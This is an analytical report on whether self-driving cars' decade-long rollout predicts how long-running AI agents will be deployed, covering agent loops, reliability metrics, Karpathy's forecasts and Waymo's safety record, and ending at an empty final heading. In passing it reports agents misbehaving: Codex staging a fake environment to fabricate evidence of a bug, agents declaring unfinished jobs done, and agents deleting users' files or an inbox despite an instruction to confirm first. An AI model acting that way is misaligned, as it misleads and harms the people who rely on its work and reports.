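# Does the slow arrival of self-driving cars predict how long-running AI agents will be deployed?

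## What is being compared: chatbots, driverless cars and software agents

AI agents are programs, built around a language model, that carry out tasks by operating other software. They can edit files, run commands, query databases and send messages, and some now do this for hours without a person approving each step. Self-driving cars seemed to be at a similar point in the mid-2010s, when they looked nearly ready. They then took about a decade to become a limited commercial service, mostly because engineers were slow to eliminate rare errors. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked on self-driving at Tesla, is among those who expect agents to follow much the same path. Skeptics reply that programmers can often undo software errors and can test work on a copy of the system before doing it for real.

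A forecaster who accepts the comparison with self-driving cars will expect unattended agents years later than one who extrapolates from test scores. An operator, meaning anyone who decides what an agent may do while nobody watches, already faces the practical question of whether to hand over long tasks, and the evidence is mixed. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models.

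A long-horizon agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task of many steps, over minutes to days, without a person approving each step. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines a task's horizon as the number of successive decisions or actions from start to completion.

### From an error to its effect

A chatbot answers a question in a single pass. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague*, stress that it has no external loop and no correction from feedback. A person reviews each output before it has any effect (per-step review), so an error does nothing until somebody acts on the answer. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, describe the reviewer as a backstop and think this arrangement allowed coding assistants to spread widely despite their imperfect reliability.

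Readers can catch a chatbot's errors only if they know enough to recognize them. Someone who asks for a drug dose because she does not know it will not notice a wrong one. Some chatbots also act without human review, such as a customer-service chatbot that grants refunds by itself, and this report counts them as agents.

In a driverless car, there is almost no chance to catch an error before it takes effect. The car makes its driving decisions onboard within milliseconds, according to Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026). Waymo, whose driverless taxis already carry the public, fits each car with two parallel computing systems because no human is there to take over if one fails. *How Zoox robotaxis make predictions while on the road* (Wessling, 2022) reported that the system used by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalculated its predictions of other road users' movements every tenth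 of a second. A twenty-minute ride would then involve 12,000 rounds of prediction, too many for a person to approve one at a time.

People do help these cars remotely. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. They respond to requests from the cars rather than watching continuously, and a car can reject their advice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, questioned seven companies in 2026 and found that all of them rely on such staff, though none would disclose how often. The staff generally do not steer or brake, and a car that loses contact with them typically pulls over. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car had passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. So "nobody checking" is slightly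 too strong for driving, but the help is occasional and comes when the car's own software recognises a difficulty.

### The agent loop

An agent consists of a language model, which can only produce text, and the software around it, called the harness, which turns some of that text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the two work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model replies with a final message.

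Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, illustrates this loop with a short task. The user asks the agent to fix the failing tests for one file of a program. On the first pass, the model requests a run of the tests, and the harness runs them and returns three failures. On the second, the model requests the contents of the file and its tests. On the third, it requests a change to the file and another run of the tests, which all pass. On the fourth, the model reports that it has fixed the fault and requests nothing more, which ends the loop.

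By the time the user reads that report, the file has already changed. More generally, Bolin points out that a software agent's main output is often the code it writes or edits on the user's machine, rather than its closing message. The agent re-ran the tests as a check, but a faulty change that passes every test still takes effect without anyone having looked at it.

The operator can require a person to approve an agent's actions. Anthropic's harness accepts a list of tools that run without approval and a list of forbidden ones, and it can hold other requests until a person approves them. If every call requires approval, a person reviews each step, as with a chatbot. With approval off, the harness feeds each result back to the model without pausing, possibly for hundreds of calls.

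An agent can lose early instructions during a long run. The prompt grows with every pass, and a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Near that limit, the harness replaces the older part of the history with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the session may be lost. For example, an instruction given at 10 p.m. to ask before deleting anything could be missing from the prompt at 3 a.m. Anthropic recommends keeping lasting rules in a separate file that the harness inserts into every request.

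Claude Code's default settings require users to approve each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5% for beginners, so many had apparently moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. The median stretch lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

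Much longer runs were possible even then. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes an experiment at the coding company Cursor in which thousands of agents worked continuously for a week and wrote most of an experimental web browser. Goldman (2026), who covered the experiment in January, recalled that models in the early days of ChatGPT could stay on a task for only a few seconds. The experiment is good evidence that agents can keep working for a long time, but weak evidence that their work is reliable, because Cursor never meant outsiders to use the browser and its chief executive said only that it "kind of works".

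### A database moved overnight

Suppose a company tells an agent to move its customer database to a new system overnight. The job takes 200 steps. In 197 of them, the agent examines the old tables, writes programs to convert the records, copies the data across, compares the two versions and fixes any mismatches. A mistake in these steps wastes time, but the company can delete the new database and start again as long as the old one is intact.

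The other three steps are irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo their effects without unacceptable expense or disruption. The agent switches customers to the new system, where they start placing orders that the old system does not contain. It also sends customers notices about the change and deletes the old copy.

An employee who wanted to review all 200 steps, at two minutes each, would need six hours and forty minutes, which is most of the night. Anthropic found a similar pressure in its records of agents that outside customers had built on its models. Some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones, and one of the two explanations the company offers is that step-by-step approval becomes less practical as the steps multiply. (A Claude model made these classifications, and it tended to see human involvement where there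 was none, so both figures are probably too high.)

### Five points of comparison

The table compares the three systems in their usual form.

| Feature | Chatbot | Driverless car | Long-horizon agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step review | Yes; the user reads each answer | No; remote staff answer when the car asks | Optional; experienced users often switch it off |
| Dependence of later steps on earlier ones | Weak | Moderate; the car reads the road afresh many times a second | Strong; later steps build on earlier results |
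| Cost of an error | Small until a reader acts on it | From a short delay to a death | From wasted time to a lost database |
| Undoing an error | Easy before anyone acts | Possible for a wrong turn, impossible for a collision | Usually possible, with important exceptions |
| Rehearsal in a copy | Hardly needed | Partial; developers have to model other road users | Good for files and databases, poor for customers and outside services |

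Agents are similar to cars in acting without review, but an agent can usually wait. A car that is unsure what to do is still in traffic, and even pulling over is a manoeuvre. The agent in the database example can stop before step 180 and leave a question for the morning, though the migration will then be late. Claude Code stops to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, although Anthropic cautions that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

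Agents also resemble driverless cars more than chatbots in how much each step depends on earlier ones, and arguably their steps are even more dependent than a car's. A driver who takes one bend too wide can correct the line, and the mistake then has little effect at the next junction. If the agent misreads at step 20 which accounts are closed, every conversion program it writes afterwards may repeat the error, and a check at step 150 that only counts the records will pass. Chen and colleagues list other such failures in long tasks: the agent loses track of an earlier decision, drifts away from its goal, or declares a half-finished job done. The agent also has chances to recover, since the loop returns a failed test or an error message as the next input. According to Zhang and colleagues, intermediate errors derail a run when the agent does not recover from them.

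Most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic, a pattern that *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) calls heavy-tailed. Driving errors follow much the same pattern, with many hard stops and missed turnings for each serious crash. But a crash can kill someone, whereas a failed migration can at worst ruin a business, so a failure rate that a company would accept for migrations could be intolerable on the road.

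Software agents differ from driverless cars in that more of their errors can be undone. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of its customers' agent actions were irreversible, a typical example being an email to a customer. At that rate, a run of 200 actions would include one or two irreversible ones; the database migration has three. However, reversibility depends heavily on precautions. A deleted file, for example, can be restored if there is a backup but is otherwise permanently lost. Willison (2026) reproduced a statement about a handful of cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had mistakenly deleted users' files. Most occurred when users had given the agent full access to the machine and turned off the sandbox, the barrier that confines an agent to a limited area.

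Software agents are also easier to rehearse. The company can copy its database and let the agent practise on real records, whereas a developer of driverless cars has to simulate pedestrians and other drivers. But the copy may differ from the original in a way that matters. Goldman (2026) reported that Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had an agent that managed a test inbox for weeks. In her real inbox, it deleted everything despite an instruction to ask for confirmation first, and she had to run to the computer to stop it.

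### Reliability, nines, stall and lag

Reliability is how consistently and predictably a system succeeds, and how limited the damage is when it fails. It differs from capability, which is the hardest thing the system can sometimes do. Drawing on aviation and nuclear engineering, Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four parts: consistency over repeated attempts, robustness to changes in wording or tools, predictability of failure, and safety, which they define narrowly as bounded harm.

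Their score for consistency shows how much reliability can differ from capability. An agent that succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts at a task scores (2*p* − 1)² for that task. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, because in both cases the operator knows what will happen. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds in 90% of attempts scores 0.64. An agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest might be, in their words, "a useful assistant yet an unacceptable autonomous system".

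To score safety, they multiply the chance that the agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the breach, and subtract the product from 1. They leave this out of their overall score because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* adds recoverability for systems that act on the outside world, and recommends measuring the whole course of a task as well as its result. For example, an agent might migrate every record correctly but expose private data along the way.

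Engineers count improvements in reliability in nines. Each nine cuts the failure rate tenfold, as from 90% success to 99%, or from 99% to 99.9%. For the company, that means going from one failed migration in ten to one in a hundred, then one in a thousand. The count needs a unit, because 99% success per step is a very different standard from 99% per migration. Rabanser and colleagues note that American aviation regulators work to a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which is nine nines per hour.

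A technology can arrive slowly because its reliability stops improving (a stall) or because deployment trails behind improving reliability (a lag). Suppose that in two years the company still forbids its agents to migrate a database unattended. If the agents fail as often as they do now, that is a stall, and more waiting will not help until somebody finds a better method. If they fail a hundredth as often but the auditors have yet to approve them, it is a lag, and it could end within months. Anthropic believes that its models can already handle more autonomy than users give them, which would be a lag. But part of its evidence is a comparison with tests in which mistakes had no real consequences, and operators have to weigh those consequences.

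## State the prediction: four things the comparison with driving might mean

Karpathy compared agents with self-driving cars in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He had led self-driving work at Tesla from 2017 to 2022. People in the industry had been calling 2025 the "year of agents". Zvi names OpenAI's Greg Brockman as one of them in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. Karpathy thought "decade of agents" was more accurate.

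He meant an agent that a company could take on in place of an employee or an intern. He thought the agents of 2025 could not fill that role because they were not intelligent enough, could not use a computer properly and did not remember what people told them. He considered these problems solvable but hard. He said the figure of ten years was an intuition, formed over about fifteen years of watching predictions about AI turn out right or wrong. Self-driving came up more than an hour and a half later, as an experience that had strengthened his view. He did not calculate the ten years from the history of self-driving, so that history alone cannot confirm or refute his estimate.

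### The march of nines

Around 2014, Karpathy rode through Palo Alto in an early Waymo car. The drive was perfect, and he concluded that self-driving cars were very close. But one perfect ride is weak evidence, because a car that fails on one ride in ten still gives nine out of ten riders a perfect ride.

He called the work that followed a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached the first nine, and each further nine takes as much work as the last. In about five years at Tesla, his team gained two or three nines (he was unsure which) and had more to go. He did not say whether he was counting failures per mile, per trip or per manoeuvre, so his account is a recollection of the pace rather than a measurement.

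Taken at face value, two or three nines in five years means one nine every 20 to 30 months. Suppose that agents now complete 90% of overnight database migrations and that a company wants 99.9%. At Tesla's pace, those two extra nines would take roughly three and a half to five years. Reaching 99.999% would require four extra nines and take about seven to ten years. The forecast can therefore be short or long at the same rate of progress, depending on how reliable the agent has to be.

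The same amount of work can also take different amounts of time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, because AI systems do a growing share of the development. More code does not necessarily mean fewer failures, but developers who work faster could also add nines of reliability faster than Tesla did.

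### Patel's objections and Karpathy's answers

Patel suggested to Karpathy the usual explanation for the slow arrival of self-driving cars, that the consequences of failure are so serious. He said human drivers make one mistake per 400,000 miles, or about one every seven years, and that a coding agent would be much harder to release if it had to meet that standard.

Karpathy had already exempted "vibe coding", in which people accept AI-written code without reading it, usually for small personal projects. He thought production software, which customers depend on, was different because a mistake can open a security hole and expose the Social Security numbers of millions of people. He described the possible harm as "almost unbounded". Patel himself then strengthened the point by noting that an agent writes code continuously. It would therefore do seven years of human work in far less than seven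 years, and a mistake that is rare per line of code could still happen often.

This answer establishes that some software errors are as serious as crashes, but not how many. A programmer can undo most faulty changes, but not the leak of a Social Security number. The comparison with driving depends on how much of an agent's work risks errors that can't be undone.

Patel also suggested that developers of driverless cars had spent much of the decade on basic perception and common sense, such as understanding a person who waves traffic down the road. Language models already have much of this. Deploying an agent in a new field might then be like taking a working driverless car to a new city, which is hard but does not take ten years. Karpathy was not convinced. He agreed that the models are more general than any driving system, but said they still made many mistakes and had gaps that somebody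 would have to fill.

Karpathy conceded more on economics. He accepted that each additional driverless taxi is another car to buy and maintain, while another copy of an agent costs little to run. He said that "bits are a million times easier" than physical things, and expected industry to adapt much faster as a result. He also roughly agreed that a car needs near-instant decisions and therefore a small model, a constraint most office work does not have.

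Karpathy denied that self-driving was finished. He said that Waymo had few cars, that they did not yet pay for themselves, and that the human driver had in some sense moved to a remote centre where passengers could not see him. He admitted that he did not know the specifics of Waymo's system. Waymo's later staffing figures suggest that he overestimated how much of the driving remote staff did, though he was right that people remained involved.

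### What changed in 2026

Within a day, the programmer Simon Willison replied in a post also titled *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (Willison, 2025), pointing out that he and Karpathy meant different things by "agent". He agreed that 2025 would not bring an AI that could replace a human employee and keep learning on the job. But he defined an agent as a model that runs tools in a loop, and by that definition good coding agents had already arrived.

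The agent that moves a database overnight falls between these definitions. It must be trustworthy when unsupervised, which Willison's definition does not require, but unlike Karpathy's employee, it does not need to remember next month what it learned tonight. Both men could therefore be right about 2025 without settling whether a company should let the agent run.

In October, Karpathy found coding agents unhelpful for nanochat, a small language-model project whose unusual code they kept misreading. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* describes a "dramatic reversal" about three months later, when he judged that the agents had crossed a threshold of coherence in December 2025. Karpathy wrote in February, with some caveats, that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (reproduced in Willison, 2026).

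By March, Karpathy was leaving agents to work alone on suitable tasks. Kahn (2026) reported in *The Karpathy Loop* that Karpathy's agents had run 700 experiments in two days. In No Priors' *Andrej Karpathy on code agents, autoresearch and the loopy era of AI*, he said he gives the agent an objective, a numerical measure of success and limits on what it may do, and then does not intervene. One overnight run improved settings that he had already tuned by hand, with two decades of research experience. In the same interview, he said he had probably not typed a line of code since December. Yet he had not given an agent full access to his email and calendar, because the technology was still "rough around the edges" and he worried about security and privacy.

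In April, Karpathy still wanted a person in charge. *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), an AI-edited record of a talk, which he checked and posted himself, compares agents to interns. One of his agents had written the payment system for a small app whose customers signed in through Google and paid through Stripe, a payments company. The agent's code matched payments to accounts by email address, so a customer who used different addresses for Google and Stripe could pay and receive nothing.

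Karpathy had thus withdrawn his verdict that agents do not work, at least for code, but not his view that they need supervision. He did not give a new number of years in the April talk. His later remarks deserve somewhat less weight because Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reported in May that he was joining Anthropic, which sells agents. Two months earlier, he had told No Priors that employees of such companies feel pressure over what they can say. In June he described working software as coming "out on a tap", in a comment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 that Willison recorded.

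### Four predictions and their tests

"Agents will go the way of self-driving cars" can mean at least four things. The table applies each meaning to the overnight migration and gives an observation that would count against it.

| Prediction | What it means for the migration | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations overstate readiness | A flawless trial on one database says little about the next hundred | Agents succeed about as often in customers' ordinary work as in demonstrations |
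| Each nine takes as much work as the last | Getting from one failure in ten to one in a thousand takes twice the work of getting to one in a hundred | Successive nines take clearly less work, or clearly more |
| Reliability stalls too low | Failures level off at, say, one in fifty, and the company has to keep a reviewer | Failures on unfamiliar databases keep falling with each new model until they are rare enough for the company |
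| Deployment lags | Failures are rare enough, but the company waits for its auditors, insurers or staff | Companies hand over the work within months of seeing that failures are rare enough |

Some of these predictions exclude each other. If each additional nine of reliability takes the same effort, more effort always adds another nine and reliability never stalls. Deployment lags, in the sense used here, only once the agent is reliable enough for the task, so a stall and a lag cannot explain the same delay. A company could still face a stall in one kind of work and a lag in another.

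**Demonstrations overstate readiness.** Karpathy holds this view most firmly. He told Patel that he is "very unimpressed by demos". Interactive demonstrations impress him a little more than prepared ones, but only a product has to handle everything customers do. His payment system, for example, would have passed any trial in which the tester used one email address throughout.

An agent can even fake a demonstration. In *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island*, Luu describes asking OpenAI's Codex in 2025 to find the change that had introduced a bug into a program. Codex named several changes that could not be responsible, then a plausible one, and produced a video in which the feature worked before that change and failed after it. When Luu repeated the test by hand, he found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to stage the result. The case gives operators a reason to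 check an agent's evidence in the real system. It is less useful for forecasting, because the gap between demonstration and product could still last six months or ten years.

**Each nine takes as much work as the last.** Karpathy expects this, and so do the researchers who proposed the four-part definition of reliability. In *New Paper*, an essay accompanying that work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan note that if recent progress continued in a straight line, agents would reach 100% reliability in three years. They reject that projection because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%, though they say they will have to wait and see.

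Karpathy's own experience doesn't fit steady progress well. He described the improvement of December 2025 as sudden, and explicitly not gradual. But he was judging how large a task he could hand over, and he published no failure rates, so agents may have become much more capable without gaining another nine of reliability. Testing the prediction properly would take many trials. On a test of 500 tasks, an agent with 99.9% reliability would fail 0.5 tasks on average and one with 99.99% reliability would fail 0.05, so both would usually get a perfect score.

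**Reliability stalls too low.** Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, made this argument in August 2023 in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes*. He blamed the trouble with driverless cars on edge cases, or unusual circumstances such as the concrete one car had just got stuck in. He argued that machine learning works well when new situations resemble the training data, but that more complicated domains produce more situations that don't, and nobody can list them all in advance. He expected the same trouble in other products, including all-purpose virtual assistants, "probably for years to come", unless researchers found new methods.

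Waymo's growth since then counts against the strongest reading of this argument, because edge cases persisted without preventing a limited service. The argument is harder to test for agents, because "years to come" sets no deadline and a supporter can always point to the latest strange failure. The strongest evidence against it would be falling failure rates on unfamiliar tasks. Better results on familiar tasks would not be enough, since Marcus already grants that these systems do well in common situations.

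Karpathy has offered a reason why progress might stall in some kinds of work and not others. In a November 2025 statement quoted by Willison, he argued that a model can practise a task if it can start afresh, make many attempts and receive an automatic score. Code often meets these conditions but humour does not, and he complained to No Priors that models still tell the joke about atoms ("they make everything up") that they told three or four years ago. In the migration, software can score whether every record arrived intact, so the agent should keep improving at copying. Software cannot score as clearly whether a given night was a sensible time to switch customers over.

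Rabanser and colleagues come close to predicting a stall. They think that high-stakes work without supervision needs three to five nines of accuracy (99.9% to 99.999%), and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to get there. They don't say whether this is because progress has stopped or because it is slow. Luu's later experience suggests that progress is continuing. Despite the faked video, he is fairly comfortable shipping a large volume of agent-written code that nobody reviews, provided it is heavily tested, and he reports having seen this produce better software than any process that relied on reviewers. But his evidence comes from software that a company can test intensively, where Karpathy's reasoning predicts the fewest problems.

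**Deployment lags.** Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known proponents of this view. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology" sets out the barriers between better AI models and effects on the economy. In the later essay with Rabanser, they place reliability among the problems of building products, and human, social and organizational obstacles at a later stage. On this view, a company with a perfectly reliable agent would still have to change its procedures, train its staff and decide who answers for a mistake. Karpathy expects such obstacles too. He mentioned law and insurance to Patel, and asked him what the agent equivalent would be of people putting traffic cones on Waymo cars.

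Investors see an opportunity in the same delay. Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026) reports that one partner at the venture capital firm urged founders to exploit the "diffusion gap" between what models can do and what large companies have deployed. Another partner called 2026 the year of agents, a year after others had said the same of 2025. Sequoia is confident that the models are ready, but it invests in companies that would profit from closing the gap.

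A lag is hard to tell from a sensible precaution. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarizes an October report in Ars Technica about a study of coding agents. The study found that the agents produced more code but no more finished software, because human review absorbed the gains. If reviewers rarely find serious faults, the companies are lagging behind what their agents can do, but if they often find them, the agents are not ready and the review is needed. A forecaster needs to know what share of changes reviewers reject for good reason, and whether that share is falling.

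Anthropic's agents already delegate hours of work to other agents, which is evidence that a lag need not be long everywhere. But Anthropic builds the agents, employs people who understand their faults, and answers to no outside customer for an internal experiment. A bank could take much longer to deploy the same software.

### Reasoning from one past technology

All four predictions draw on a single history, in which the possible causes of delay occurred together. During the same years, the developers of driverless cars had impressive demonstrations, rare errors that were hard to remove, expensive vehicles and regulators to satisfy. The history shows that a long delay is possible. But nobody can tell how much each cause contributed without comparing driverless cars with an otherwise similar technology that had cheap copies or harmless errors.

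The length of the delay depends on which start and end points are chosen. Karpathy mentioned a truck that drove itself at Carnegie Mellon University in 1986, and he will not count self-driving as finished until people no longer need a driving licence. By those markers, the delay was almost forty years long at the time of the interview and still growing. The time between his ride in Palo Alto and the first thousands of driverless taxis was about a decade.

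Karpathy's choice of driving as the precedent also partly reflects his background. He told Patel that many of his intuitions come from the five years he spent working on self-driving cars. With chatbots as the precedent, the predicted timetable would be far faster, but chatbots spread with a person reading every answer, so they are a poor guide to unattended work.

Karpathy has drawn two different lessons from driving. In October 2025 he stressed that errors can have serious consequences, which implies slow deployment for agents that write production software. In March 2026 he told No Priors that most self-driving startups from ten years earlier had not survived, which he took as a warning about robots. He expected robots to trail well behind digital work because physical machines are difficult and need a lot of capital. On that reading, agents will be deployed quickly, and the history of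 driving is mainly a guide to robotics. Which reading is better depends on whether rare errors or the expense of building and running cars did more to hold driverless taxis back.

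## Establish what happened in driving: how reliability was gained and service expanded

Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, took eleven years to launch a driverless taxi service for the public, which at first covered only part of one metropolitan area. Waymo needed six more years to reach about a dozen others. Rare errors caused much of the delay. Their rate was also hard to measure, which made it difficult to show that the cars were ready.

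### From safety drivers to driverless taxis

Google began its self-driving car project in 2009 and made it a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. At first every car carried a safety driver, an employee who sat at the wheel and took over when necessary. The table shows how Waymo removed safety drivers from its cars and what human help remained.

| Date | What the cars did, and where | Human help |
|---|---|---|
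| 2009–2015 | Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles on public roads | Safety driver |
| October 2015 | A blind man rode alone through Austin in a prototype with no steering wheel | Nobody in the car |
| 2017 | Waymo tested cars with an empty driver's seat in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix | An employee in the back seat |
| December 2018 | Waymo began charging for rides in the Phoenix suburbs | Safety driver on most rides |
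| October 2020 | Waymo offered driverless rides to the general public in about 50 square miles of the same suburbs | Remote assistance |
| August 2023 | California let Waymo and its rival Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour | Remote assistance |
| October 2023 | California suspended Cruise's driverless permits | Cruise returned in 2024, with safety drivers |
| November 2025 | Waymo began taking the public onto freeways | Remote assistance |
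| November 2026 | Waymo ran taxis on city streets in more than a dozen areas, but took passengers off freeways | Remote assistance, with trained specialists in the car for freeway tests |

In the early years, safety drivers handled much of the difficult driving. Lee (2010), in *A Bet*, noted that they took control when the car approached something tricky, such as a pedestrian or a cyclist. The public service in Phoenix began five years after the solo ride in Austin. Engineers could choose the route and time for a single ride, but a taxi has to go wherever its passengers want. Waymo made this easier by starting in suburbs with wide streets and little rain.

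Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, expanded quickly and had about 600 cars in three states by 2023. That October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but the software did not recognize this exception. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company's driverless permits and said Cruise had misrepresented safety information. General Motors gave up the robotaxi business in December 2024.

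Waymo kept growing, but more slowly than its early figures suggested. Its weekly rides rose 25-fold in two years, from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. At that pace, they would have reached a million by early 2026. Instead, they roughly doubled over the next nineteen months, to just over half a million in November 2026 (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The service area widened faster in this later period. The roboticist Rodney Brooks counted five major cities in 2025, and a year later *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) listed 13 operating areas.

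Remote assistance made this growth possible, but Waymo's ratio of roughly one assistant to 43 cars works only when few cars need help at once. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026) describes a power cut in December 2025 that knocked out traffic signals across a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treated the dead signals as four-way stops, but some asked a remote assistant to confirm, and the requests came in faster than the staff could clear them. Cars stood at intersections while human drivers steered around them. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo later reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that night. But cars that run the same software tend to ask for help at the same moment, so the average ratio is a poor guide to how many assistants are needed during a widespread disruption.

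### Why proof took so long

Developers could not rely on test driving alone to prove statistically that their cars were safe, because human drivers kill people so rarely per mile. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock calculated how much driving such a proof would take.

They started from the 32,719 people who died on American roads in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles. That is a probability *F* of 0.0000000109 per mile. A car with this death rate completes one mile without a death with probability 1 − *F*, and *n* miles with probability (1 − *F*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that a new car is safer than this, its clean run must be so long that a car with the human death rate would complete it only 5% of the time:

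(1 − *F*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*).

The top of that fraction is almost exactly −3, and for a very small *F*, the bottom is almost exactly −*F*. The answer is therefore about 3/*F*, or 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The same calculation works for any task that either succeeds or fails. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs about 3/*p* trials with no failures. A company that wants to show that its agent fails at fewer than one database migration in a hundred needs about 300 migrations without a failure, and for one in a thousand it needs about 3,000. Each additional nine of reliability therefore takes ten times as much testing to demonstrate as the last, even if Karpathy is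 right that each takes the same amount of engineering work.

A car exactly as safe as human drivers would nearly always fail the test, because it would be involved in an average of three deaths over 275 million miles. A car ten times safer would still have about a one-in-four chance of failing. If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below the human rate, would require 8.8 billion miles of driving, which would take the same 100 cars about 400 years.

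Injuries are easier to study because they are about seventy times as common as deaths. By the 3/*p* rule, about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that self-driving cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. Google had driven only 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015, and two of its 11 crashes had injured someone, so its record could not show even that.

Engineers had run into this limit before. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, complained that Kalra and Paddock mention neither of two aerospace papers from almost 25 years earlier. In the same exchange, Phil Koopman, a driverless-car safety researcher, called their report dated because later work had identified many further threats to such calculations. One difficulty is that developers keep changing the software, and the miles an old version drove safely are no evidence that an update hasn't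 introduced a new fault.

### Waymo's record through June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's figure. But those miles do not prove that the cars cause fewer deaths. Waymo says it still has too few miles to compare fatal crashes on their own, and the total combines many versions of its software.

Waymo therefore compares more common outcomes. It takes its own crashes from the reports that federal regulators require, and the human rate from police records in the same counties. It counts every crash in which another party touched a moving Waymo car, regardless of fault. It weights the human rate toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury figure to compensate.

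By this method, Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82% fewer, or roughly 180 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020. Waymo's cars had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, or about three instead of 58. This makes Waymo about 0.75 nines better than human drivers at avoiding injury crashes and 1.3 nines better at avoiding serious ones.

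An independent study found a smaller advantage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, judged for itself which crashes were serious enough for a police report. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68% according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo did worse than human drivers in one of its four cities, Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's own later figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin, but they cover a longer period and a different kind of crash.

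Both studies describe a limited kind of driving. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, does not adjust for the time of day and covers no city with much snow. Quartz (2026) reported analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. The human drivers in the comparison include drunk and distracted ones, so a careful, sober driver would be harder to beat.

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) argued in January that the question was still open. Waymo's own account supports Zipper on deaths. He is also right about other companies, since IIHS could obtain mileage only for Waymo. But there is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries than human drivers on city streets in the areas it serves. Waymo would have to be hiding or misclassifying hundreds of injury crashes for an advantage this large not to be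 real, and federal rules require it to report them.

It is harder to tell whether the cars are still improving. After 170 million miles, Waymo reported 92% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer after 220 million. A total of about three serious crashes would fit both of those figures as well as the latest one, which would mean almost none in the most recent 100 million miles. (The true number could be higher, because Waymo does not classify a crash as serious until it has the police report.)

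The overall reduction in injury crashes was 82% in all three updates, but the cars' own errors may have kept falling. Nearly half of the remaining injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions with another vehicle, including some in which another driver hit a Waymo car from behind, and better software can prevent few crashes of that last kind.

### What produced the gains

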